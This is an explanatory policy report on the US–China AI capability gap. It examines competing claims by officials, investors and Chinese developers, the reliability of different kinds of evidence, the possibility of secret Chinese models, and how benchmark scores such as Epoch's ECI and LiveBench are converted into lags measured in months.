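# Is China Ahead or Behind in AI? The Evidence on Chinese Capability, Chinese Participation in AI Safety Talks, and the Use of Both in US Policy

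## What the dispute is about, and the terms it uses

American and Chinese companies build almost all frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Officials, executives and commentators disagree about which country leads, and by how much. Some think China is much further along than the West assumes, and perhaps about to overtake the United States. Others think the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by some months and are not catching up.

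Estimates of the American lead in AI can be hard to reconcile, even when they come from the same year. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote in July that the lead had seemingly shrunk "from months to weeks". Later in the year, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the possible gap at up to nine months. New models released in between account for part of the difference. But people who argue about the gap often mean different things by it, and US policy on chip sales, safety rules and talks with Beijing is based partly on their conclusions.

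The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022), the Commerce Department tied the rules to an aim that Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had set out a month earlier, to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". Because the goal is the size of the lead, any estimate of the lead is also used to judge the rules, and people draw opposite conclusions from it. When Chinese AI models' test scores rose in autumn 2026, The Business Times wrote in *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) that the gains raised questions about the usefulness of the restrictions. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, describes people in Washington who wanted stricter controls so that the lead would grow.

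Those people also told Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, that a bigger lead would make them more comfortable with pacing, which means slowing the development of frontier models so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead, because a longer delay would let Chinese projects pull ahead. By that reasoning, a lead of weeks allows almost no delay for safety rules, while a lead of a year allows a good deal. When Qian asked how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer.

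The perceived gap affects what each government expects to gain from agreeing to mutual limits on AI. One that thinks it is far ahead may believe the limits would favour its rival, while one that thinks it is behind may suspect they would keep it there.

### Five meanings of "ahead"

A country's **best released model** is its most capable model that people outside the developer can use. Most published estimates of the gap compare this one model from each country, so they don't show how many companies are close behind. A country could have the best model but fewer such companies. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones.

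**The best unreleased model.** Developers train, test and use models internally before the public sees them, and never release some of them. Outsiders cannot test these unreleased models, so claims about them depend on what insiders choose to disclose. The delay also distorts comparisons of released models, because a company that releases a model as soon as training ends will look closer to the frontier than one that holds back a finished model for months.

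The **inputs to future models** include chips, electricity, data, researchers and money. They affect what a country can build next, so they help forecast its capability, but having them is not the same as having that capability. In one of Qian's examples, abundant electricity does little for a developer who lacks advanced chips.

**Adoption across the economy** means how widely companies, public services and households use AI, whoever made it. It matters a great deal to the Chinese government. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) contrasts Washington's talk of a "race to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) with Chinese policy discussion of industrial and economic uses. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) describes Chinese developers as "racing along other axes of progress", partly because of the constraints on their industry. If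 the two governments want different things from AI, each can be ahead by its own measure.

**Military use.** Armed forces can use AI for planning, logistics, intelligence and autonomous weapons. The US government cited such uses to justify its chip controls in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). China's 2017 national AI plan, translated in DigiChina's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), lists defence among the fields where AI should be in wide use by 2025. A country that leads in chatbots may not lead in military AI, because an army can do a lot with an older model that it has built into its equipment and training.

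Popular accounts often leave out some of these. *The US is winning the AI race*, from the news site SAN, gives five measures: benchmark scores, adoption, and three inputs (compute, talent and investment). It omits unreleased models and military use, which are the hardest to observe.

A country can lead on one measure of AI and trail on another. *China Is Starting to Pull Ahead of US in AI Race* (Wilkins, 2026) cites two figures from Stanford University's annual AI report. China leads in one form of adoption, deploying industrial robots at nearly nine times the American rate. It trails in one input, private investment in AI, which was more than 20 times as large in the United States as in China in 2025. Neither figure shows which country's best model is better, and the investment figure leaves out Chinese state money, which RAND describes as substantial.

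### The companies, testers and ministries

Five Chinese developers come up most often.

- DeepSeek, a company founded in 2023, startled stock markets in January 2025 with R1, a model that it offered as the equal of a leading OpenAI one.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models; it also owns the South China Morning Post, which published Chow's article.
- Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, makes the Kimi models.
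- Z.ai, which many sources still call Zhipu, makes the GLM models.
- ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, runs Doubao, which earns more than its Chinese rivals among AI apps.

On the American side, OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models it runs on, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini. Unlike the other two, Google could fund AI research from a large existing business.

Three organisations do much of the measurement of AI capability. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests models for the US government. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. Epoch AI, an independent research group, combines the results of many tests into a single scale of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

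In both governments, several bodies share responsibility for AI. In Washington, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces the export controls, and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy help it decide which foreign companies go on its restricted list. The White House led on the September 2026 summit with China. In Beijing, the State Council, China's cabinet, sets national plans, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology turns them into shorter programmes such as the one in DigiChina's *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020* (2018). The Cyberspace Administration regulates chatbots and other online AI services, and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs speaks for China on agreements with other countries. The security services also take an interest in AI. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that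 hostile forces could use it against China's political system, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

### The vocabulary

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics or programming problems, that testers use to score and compare models. Developers can tune a model to a benchmark whose questions are public. A *held-out test* is a benchmark that its makers keep private to prevent this. A *lag* or *gap in months* is the time since a leading American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score.

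An *open-weight model* is one whose weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour, are available for anyone to download. Users can run and modify the model on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall the weights once they are released. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight. DeepSeek (2025) released R1 under a licence that lets anyone use it commercially, but OSAI Index's *DeepSeek R1* entry, part of a catalogue that grades models on openness, notes that the company left its main training data largely undocumented. Outsiders can therefore run R1 but cannot retrace how DeepSeek made it.

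*Compute* is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers need to train a model and run it for users. A company can own its chips or rent time on someone else's. Tom's Hardware describes data centres elsewhere in Asia renting capacity to Chinese companies, so the chips inside China supply only part of the compute that Chinese developers use.

*Export controls* are US rules that restrict the sale or supply of chips, chipmaking tools or AI models to foreign buyers. They work mainly through licences. A seller must apply to the government for one before shipping certain items or dealing with certain customers, and the government may refuse.

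*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can be far cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. It is an ordinary technique, and DeepSeek used it openly to make six small models from R1. The dispute is over distillation without permission from the company that owns the stronger model, which American officials accuse Chinese developers of doing on an industrial scale.

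*Official dialogue*, or track 1, takes place between governments. One example is the talks on AI governance that Beijing confirmed in May 2026 (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). *Unofficial dialogue*, or track 2, brings together scholars, scientists or former officials, who can speak more freely than diplomats but cannot commit anyone to anything. An *incident channel* is an agreed line by which Washington and Beijing would warn each other of serious AI incidents.

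The two governments use different names for their talks on AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) refers to an "AI Dialogue". According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" because President Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. The American name does not mean that the talks cover only AI more capable than people.

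### A short chronology

- 20 July 2017: China's State Council releases its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan.
- 7 October 2022: The US Commerce Department announces broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China.
- 1–2 November 2023: Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government (2023) announces on the opening day that 28 countries, including the United States and China, have agreed the Bletchley Declaration.
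- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1.
- 23–25 September 2026: President Xi Jinping makes a state visit to the United States, and the two governments agree on an AI dialogue and an incident channel.

### How far to trust each kind of evidence

Testimony is the hardest evidence to check, though it is the easiest to find. A chip seller, a laboratory that wants lighter regulation and a politician who wants tougher export rules all have reasons to say China is ahead or behind, depending on which helps their case. But insiders know things that outside tests cannot measure, and their testimony is often the only evidence about unreleased models.

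Other people can check public test scores by repeating the test, particularly on an open-weight model. But tuning can inflate the scores, and rankings quickly become outdated. ABC News reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell several places within about two months of its release as American companies launched new models. Scorers also revise their methods, so a country's position can change even when its models have not.

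Government institutes can write held-out tests and may get access that the public lacks, but they answer to governments with a stake in the result. CAISI belongs to the same department that runs the chip controls, which is a good reason to look at how it chose its tests, though it doesn't prove bias.

Counts of chips, researchers and dollars are imperfect measures of AI capability. Secrecy makes some resources hard to count, such as smuggled and rented chips, and two laboratories with the same hardware can produce very different models.

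Forensic evidence of copying comes mostly from the companies that complain of it, because they hold the records of who queried their models. Those records may show thousands of suspicious requests, but whether a rival trained on the answers, and how much that improved its model, must be inferred.

Records of use show what people did, which test scores cannot, but people choose models for price as well as quality. Each record also covers only some of the use. The Los Angeles Times' *The U.S.-China AI gap has closed* (2026) cites figures from OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models that can count only the traffic passing through it. Military use leaves even fewer public traces, and a contract or a parade is weak evidence of what works in the field.

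Diplomatic and legal records are reliable on what governments signed, ordered or promised, but much less reliable on what happened afterwards. China's 2017 plan set a goal of world-leading AI by 2030. People who cite it as proof of Chinese strength mistake an ambition for an achievement, which Qian considers a common error.

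## What officials, executives and Chinese developers have said

Even before ChatGPT was released, people were warning that China would take the lead in AI. Some gave a date, so anyone can now check their predictions. Most had a company to fund, a product to sell or a policy to promote, and some partly retracted their statements within days.

### Claims that China is ahead or soon will be

In September 2018 Kai-Fu Lee, a former president of Google China, told a conference in San Francisco that the United States was ahead in AI but that China would take the lead in five years. The Register's *China will overtake America as leading AI superpower, warns ex-Google Beijing bigwig* (2018) noted that Lee ran Sinovation Ventures, which invested in AI startups in both countries. NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the 'AI superpowers' war against the US* reported that Lee, speaking at New York University,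 thought China could pass the United States in business AI in as few as two years.

Lee believed that AI had moved from discovery to implementation. In a talk reported by Stanford Engineering, he said that for most applications "young AI engineers will suffice", and that China had those engineers and a huge population producing data. He granted that the United States led in fundamental research by at least ten years. But *A tale of two tech giants* (Xing, 2018) reported that he thought this lead gave it little advantage, because academics publish their results. His forecast therefore depended on nobody making another big breakthrough in the meantime.

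Graham Allison of Harvard and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made a similar case in 2020 in the Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* They called China a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in applying AI and thought it was on course to overtake the United States within the decade. Their evidence included mobile payments, face and voice recognition, patents, research papers and numbers of computer science graduates. They thought brain power mattered more than computing power in AI, but expected the United States to stay ahead in advanced semiconductors for another ten years. That lead has turned out to matter more than it seemed to in 2020.

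Schmidt also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Its 2021 report called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. A later article in China Leadership Monitor used the essay as an example of how focusing on research and development can make China look stronger than it is.

Nicolas Chaillan, the US Air Force's first chief software officer, told the Financial Times in October 2021 that the United States had "no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years" and that it was "already a done deal". He had just resigned in protest at the military's slow digital transformation. Chaillan later wrote that he had never said the country had lost, only that it would lose if it did not act. The Army's chief information officer, Raj Iyer, told reporters that the claim was "absolutely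 not true", according to Breaking Defense. Both men had a stake in the dispute. Iyer was defending the department he worked for, and Chaillan was the founder of a cybersecurity company that sold to federal agencies, according to Verdict. Chaillan had seen the Pentagon's weaknesses at first hand during his three years there, but he had learned much less there about China's strengths.

On 26 January 2025, six days after DeepSeek released R1, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". Hetzner (2025), in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'*, took R1 as a sign that China had caught up and might be about to pull ahead. Investors were preparing to sell, and Nvidia's shares looked likely to open more than 10% down. But the comparison overstates R1's achievement, because Sputnik was the first satellite, while R1 roughly matched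 an earlier OpenAI model, o1. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had paid for a campaign against a Californian AI safety bill in 2024. Transformer quotes its warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, gave three different accounts of the race in about a week. In late October 2025 he said that the United States was "well ahead today". On 5 November he told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race". Later that day he said in a statement that China was "nanoseconds behind". Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025) reports these remarks alongside his business interests. US rules barred Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips in China, a market Huang valued at $50 billion, and he was also complaining about new AI rules in American states. Nolan (2025) likewise pointed to a possible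 vested interest. A month later Huang described Nvidia as "generations ahead" of China in chips and said China's energy capacity was growing "straight up", according to Fortune (2025). These narrower remarks are more useful than his verdicts on the race because they concern specific inputs that others can measure.

### Claims that China is behind

*The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding, Foreign Affairs, June 2023) is the best-known argument that Americans overrate Chinese AI. Toner, Xiao and Ding wrote that China was "years, not months" behind in large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Chinese researchers had told them the gap was at least two or three years.

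They also examined the publicity around WuDao 2.0, a 2021 Beijing model that had impressed Forbes with ten times as many parameters, or weights, as OpenAI's GPT-3. Its makers had combined several models, which inflated the count, and extra parameters do little without more data and compute to match. Most of the Chinese models they studied ran on American hardware, with 17 using Nvidia chips and only three using Chinese-made ones. They recalled the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American officials based policy on exaggerated estimates of Soviet strength. They were arguing for a policy themselves, since they wanted Congress to regulate AI without worrying that China would surge ahead.

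In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an interview published the same month, Ding gave a shorter lag, saying that Chinese laboratories had taken one and a half to two years to match GPT-3. He had reviewed 26 Chinese models and found nothing like InstructGPT, the OpenAI method of improving a model with human feedback that led to ChatGPT. He said this suggested that China lacked ideas and engineering experience as well as resources.

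By the middle of the decade, even people who thought China was behind estimated the gap in months. David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, said in June 2025 that China was not years behind: "Maybe they're 3-6 months," Alper reported for Reuters. The White House then said he meant only models and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*. In January 2026, President Trump said the United States led by a lot, but experts told PolitiFact the lead was a matter of months.

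In June 2026, after leaving his post, Sacks said on television, "We're only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts," according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. He was arguing against what he called an FDA for AI, a regulator that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. A year earlier, when his estimate of the lead was about three months shorter, he had also used it to warn against too much regulation. Sacks is an investor in several companies with a stake in the outcome, including Meta, Amazon and xAI, according to Transformer.

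Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, used a similar number to defend export controls. After DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, he wrote that the American lead was roughly seven months and might be growing, because US companies were using AI to speed up their own research. He credited the lead partly to the chip restrictions, and predicted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) that closing the loopholes would extend it to years. VOA reported that after the September 2026 summit he said the United States was still ahead but China was close enough to believe it could catch up.

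The view of Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, is harder to place on a single scale. He contrasts the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies are putting into data centres with Chinese work on efficiency, adoption and physical integration, including robots. In autumn 2026 he spoke to VOA about which AI accidents the two governments should report to each other, and did not estimate the gap.

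### What Chinese developers say about themselves

In July 2024, six months before R1, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng estimated that Chinese developers needed four times the computing power to get the same result. They needed twice as much because their model designs and training methods were less efficient, and twice as much again because they got less out of their data. In the interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said money had never been the company's problem; "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Liang thought the real gap was between originality and imitation, rather than the one or two years people often spoke of.

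R1 didn't make his peers much more confident. On 10 January 2026 several of them met at AGI-Next, a conference in Beijing. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (Z.ai), said that Chinese open-weight releases might make people think China had overtaken America, but that "our gap might still be widening", because most American models were closed. Lin Junyang (Justin Lin), who then led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that American compute exceeded China's by a factor of ten to a hundred. He said American laboratories put a huge amount of their compute into next-generation research, while serving existing customers used up most of his own team's. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates both talks.

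Lin also gave a Chinese company less than a 20% chance of surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic in the next three to five years, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. One speaker thought even that might be "highly optimistic", eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reported. But Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to the Chinese internet company Tencent, thought China could realistically catch up in three to five years. He saw the main obstacles as China's lack of machines for making advanced chips and its shortage of researchers willing to bet on unproven ideas.

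These people had interests too. A developer who complains about chips may hope for help from Beijing, and one who plays down Chinese progress may hope Washington will leave the rules alone. But Zhipu had just listed its shares in Hong Kong, and the founder of a newly listed company doesn't usually volunteer that it may be falling further behind. Lin's and Liang's complaints about compute also fit DeepSeek's experience in April, when it acknowledged that it lacked the chips to offer the larger version of V4 to most customers.

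DeepSeek wrote in its technical report on V4 that the model trailed the frontier "by approximately 3 to 6 months". The Council on Foreign Relations quotes the passage and adds that the American models DeepSeek considered comparable were about half a year old, which suggests a gap near the upper end of that range. Other estimates are higher. McGuire put the American lead at seven months, and CAISI, the US government's testing body, has put it at about eight.

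Liang seems to have told investors much the same in private. In minutes of a four-hour meeting, leaked in late July 2026, he expected America to keep its lead in capability for now, while China pushed down the price of AI for the world. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* analyses the minutes, and The Low Down published translated extracts, warning that Liang has not confirmed the recording behind them. In the extracts he attributes part of the gap to expert-labelled training data, which American companies started working on earlier. He said half of DeepSeek's core researchers were now doing this work, and he expected Chinese developers to have the problem fairly well under control within a year. If the minutes are genuine, they are unusually good evidence of the gap, because a founder raising money has a strong incentive to make his company sound closer to the lead.

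### How the predictions turned out

The 2025 State of AI report predicted that a Chinese laboratory would take first place on a major leaderboard within a year. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* specifies that a win on a narrow task would not count.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lee, 2018 | China leads in business AI in as few as two years, and in AI generally by 2023 | Wrong for language models, where China was still one and a half to three years behind in 2023. Hard to judge for business uses |
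| Allison and Schmidt, 2020 | China overtakes the US in applying AI in the decade ahead | Not due until about 2030 |
| Chaillan, 2021 | The US has no chance against China in 15 to 20 years | Not due until 2036 at the earliest |
| Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023 | No imminent Chinese surge in language models | Right that China would not take the lead, wrong about how fast it would close in |
| State of AI, 2025 | A Chinese laboratory tops a major leaderboard within a year | Chinese models had reached the top five by summer 2026, but not first place |
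| Lin, January 2026 | Less than a 20% chance that a Chinese company passes OpenAI or Anthropic in three to five years | Not due until 2029 at the earliest |

Lee's forecast failed because it assumed there would be no breakthrough of the kind that large language models turned out to be, a risk he had flagged himself, and the country with the stronger research produced them. Allison and Schmidt similarly expected China to have the advantage in a decade of implementation and the United States to have it in a decade of breakthroughs. They also predicted that by 2025 the United States would be second in the most-cited 1% of AI papers. That looks doubtful, since The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) still described the United States as ahead in research and citations, although it did not use that exact measure.

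The 2023 article made the opposite mistake. It described the gap of the time fairly well, but about twenty months later R1 was only 0.4% behind o1 in the scores that Caixin Global (2026) reports from Stanford University's AI Index. The article had allowed that Chinese developers might "yet turn a corner", and they more or less did. Predictions that Chinese models would go on to overtake after R1 were no more accurate, since by March 2026 the best Chinese model in the same index was 2.7% behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came closer that summer, when the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, but by September it was ninth.

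Huang's prediction isn't in the table because he gave no date, and "going to win" could remain unfulfilled for decades without being wrong.

### Could China have stronger models in secret?

Nearly all estimates of the gap rest on models that outsiders can use. In June 2026 Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, suggested that China's best models might not be among them. "It is quite possible they have things privately that are really, really good," he told Axios in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. He thought Americans were arrogant to assume otherwise, but gave no evidence that such models exist. Qian describes the same worry in Washington, where people who accept that China trails on benchmarks still wonder whether it has a secret advantage.

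In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch, according to Transformer, which cites the New Yorker.

The idea has some basis, because Chinese developers do hide things. In 2024 DeepSeek admitted to owning 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, while the analyst Dylan Patel guessed that it had more than 50,000 newer, faster chips. DeepSeek did not disclose which chips it used to train V4, and US officials say it used smuggled ones. In the leaked minutes, Liang mentions that the company can "acquire some noncompliant chips". Clever design can also make up for some missing hardware. And if China's army or intelligence services had a frontier model, they would have good reason not to sell access to it.

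But the models DeepSeek trained on its undisclosed chips still trailed American models at release. A secret Chinese lead would require far more chips than a few smuggled shipments, and it ought to leave evidence.

If Lin's estimate is right, a project on the American scale would need many times the compute that Chinese companies are known to have. China's government would probably have to gather chips from several companies, and Transformer reports no concerted move to do so. It would also be odd to keep a large reserve of chips idle or secret while DeepSeek could not serve its own flagship model.

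A secret project would need many of the country's best researchers, and colleagues would notice if they stopped publishing or left their jobs. In January 2026 the technical leaders of Zhipu, Moonshot, Qwen and Tencent all spoke at the same public event. DeepSeek stayed away, reportedly because it was working on a new model, and released V4 three months later. Secrets are also hard to keep in this industry. An investor meeting held by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, leaked.

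Power is harder to hide than people, because a data centre big enough to train a frontier model needs substations and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. The pictures cannot show what the chips are doing, so a government could still disguise a secret project as an ordinary cloud data centre.

Chinese developers compete fiercely, so a company that held back a much better model would lose customers to its rivals. The company could also use that model to build the next one, and Liang told investors that DeepSeek's first aim is for its models to be useful to DeepSeek itself. A large private lead should therefore soon appear as a sudden jump in the company's releases, and DeepSeek's V4 was not such a jump.

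There were also early signs of DeepSeek's R1, the model usually cited as a Chinese surprise. DeepSeek had published its methods and started a price war in China in May 2024, and ChinaTalk was calling it the Chinese lab to watch before the full R1 came out.

None of this rules out a secret Chinese lead in a narrow area. A model built only to break into computer systems might need much less compute than a general one, and a security service would not submit it to a public leaderboard. Stamos works in computer security, and his warning is most plausible there, but little evidence supports it as a claim that China leads in general-purpose AI.

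American companies also hold models back. The gap between the two countries' finished models is the gap between their releases, plus the time the American developer waited before releasing, minus the time the Chinese developer waited. If the gap between releases is seven months, China could secretly be level with the US only if its developers typically held models back seven months longer than American developers did.

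Public evidence on these delays suggests that American developers wait longer to release their models than Chinese developers do. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, admirers compared it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic already had two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the Trump administration was still debating how they should be released, according to Axios. By July, Fable 5 was available and ranked above every Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's list.

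## Public test scores and how they become a gap in months

Liang, Sacks and McGuire all gave the gap in months, but benchmarks only give each model a score. Analysts convert the difference between two scores into a length of time in two ways, which can give quite different answers from the same scores.

### From points to months

One way to turn test scores into a time gap is to use the usual definition of a lag and count the days since an American model first scored as high as the best Chinese model does today. The other is to divide the difference between the two countries' best scores by the number of points the leaders usually gain in a year.

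The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a convenient scale for trying both. It is fixed so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and its ECI score is 157.33. The first American model to reach that level was GPT-5.4 Pro, which scores 158.55 and came out on 5 March, 133 days (4.4 months) before K3. The leader in July was Claude Fable 5 with 162.48, 5.15 points above K3. At 14 points a year, that gap is also 4.4 months.

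That agreement is partly luck. The table repeats both sums for other dates in 2026, using the scores that Epoch had on 1 September.

| Date | Best Chinese model | First US model to reach its score | Lag by looking back | Lag by dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March | Kimi K2.5 (148.22) | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 7.2 months | 8.9 months |
| 15 July | Qwen3.7-Max (153.55) | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | 7.1 months | 7.7 months |
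| 16 July | Kimi K3 (157.33) | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 4.4 months | 4.4 months |
| 1 September | Kimi K3 (157.33) | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 5.9 months | 4.4 months |

The lag by looking back fell from 7.1 months to 4.4 on the day K3 came out. It then grew by a day every day, and would keep growing until a Chinese developer released a better model. The lag by dividing did not change during that time, because no new model raised either country's best score. People can therefore make the gap look smaller or larger by choosing whether to quote the lag by looking back on the day of a big Chinese release or a few months later.

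The scores are also too uncertain to justify the decimals. Epoch's 90% range for K3 runs from 154.74 to 159.70. If the American scores are held fixed, the lag is 7.1 months at the bottom of that range and 2.8 months at the top.

Neither calculation shows how long China would need to catch up, which depends on how fast both Chinese and American models improve from here.

### Why Epoch reported four months and not seven

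In May 2026 Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, which outsiders can use but not download. From 1 January to 28 May the open models trailed by an average of 8 points. Epoch AI reported an average lag of four months, which it measured by looking back to when closed models had reached the same scores. Dividing the 8 points by a rate of 14 points a year would instead give a lag of about seven months.

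Most of the difference comes from how Epoch handles near-ties. Because every ECI score is an estimate, Epoch recalculates the whole scale many times using random resamples of the benchmark results. It counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed model if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. This rule is generous to open models. When Epoch instead required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

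The remaining month or so probably comes from the uneven pace of progress. Dividing the 8 points by the yearly rate assumes that the leaders improve smoothly, but the top score jumps when a company releases a new model and stays flat between releases. The yearly rate also comes from a later version of the scale than the 8 points do. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.35 in the May data and 161.71 in the September data.

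Epoch compared the 8 points to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. So the same 8 points can be converted to four, six, seven or eight and a half months without an arithmetic error. Six months is closest to what people usually mean by catching up, because that calculation requires a higher score and uses the dates of real models.

### The gap between the two countries

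Epoch AI found that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and that American developers built every model that led the scale. Epoch measured the lag by looking back from each day, counting scores within one point as equal. The data stop in December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

The lag ranged from four to 14 months. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. GPT-4 led the scale for roughly a year, and Epoch AI found that no later model had led for much more than three months. The top American score barely rose for much of that time, so the lag grew long in months without growing much in points. This episode also raises the average lag.

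In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported a newer Epoch comparison that put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. By then neither model was its country's best, so this is only a rough guide to the national gap, but it is close to the older average. The table above gives about seven months for March and between four and seven for the summer, so the lag on Epoch's scale has fluctuated without a clear trend. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* found much the same on another index in May, and contrasted it with the widening gap that CAISI had reported.

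The lag at release has been falling when measured on a different scale, the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used it to measure how many days each major open-weight model was behind the best closed models at release. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when its weights came out, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's next model, was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind by 3 December.

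These figures are lower than Epoch's partly because Raschka measured the lag on release days, when it is smallest. He also counted from the day the weights became public, which can be later than the day people could first use the model. But he measured each launch the same way, so the fall from 130 days to 64 is some evidence that new Chinese models are arriving closer to the frontier. That evidence comes from three launches and doesn't show what happened between them.

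### Open-weight models are not all Chinese

Writers often use the lag of open-weight models as a stand-in for the lag of Chinese models, though the two can differ. Epoch noted that the two gaps closely resemble each other because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the frontier American ones are closed.

The best American open-weight model in early December was Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka put 177 days behind the frontier, nearly twice the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro. In 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when it came out, so the open-weight lag for that period is partly an American company's lag.

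Some Chinese models are also closed, at least at first. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only through its own service. Z.ai withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 at launch because of the model's hacking abilities, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A count of open-weight models on launch day would have left out one of China's two best models.

Comparing a lag for Chinese models with a lag for open-weight models can suggest a trend where there is none. In October 2025, Epoch put the open-weight lag at three months for the period since January 2023. Its 2026 estimate was four months, so the gap had grown slightly on that measure. Comparing the 2026 figure with Epoch's seven-month lag for Chinese models would instead suggest that the gap had nearly halved, even though the seven-month estimate covers almost the same period as the three-month one.

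Tom's Hardware's estimate of up to nine months has a similar problem. The article took Mozilla's figure of three to six months for open-weight models, applied it to Chinese models, and added time for tighter chip rules and American defences against distillation.

### Three percent behind

Changes in the gap have looked much more dramatic in percentages than in months. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, tracks the gap on LiveBench, a benchmark of questions, puzzles and other tasks. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports his finding that the gap averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June. The Business Times reported that it was 3% by 5 October, when DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4.

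A gap of 3% could easily amount to half a year, though converting it to months requires the date on which an American model first scored 81.1. LiveBench scores cannot go above 100, and leaders tend to gain less each year as they run out of questions to get right. Suppose the best American score on a test rises from 60 to 80 in one year and from 80 to 83 in the next. A gap of 2.3 points equals about six weeks of progress in the first year and more than nine months in the second, although the percentage is nearly the same.

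The same gap looks larger if we count failures instead of successes. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points out of 100 and Anthropic's lost 16.6, so DeepSeek's lost about 14% more. The failure rate may be more useful to a company that wants an AI agent to work without supervision.

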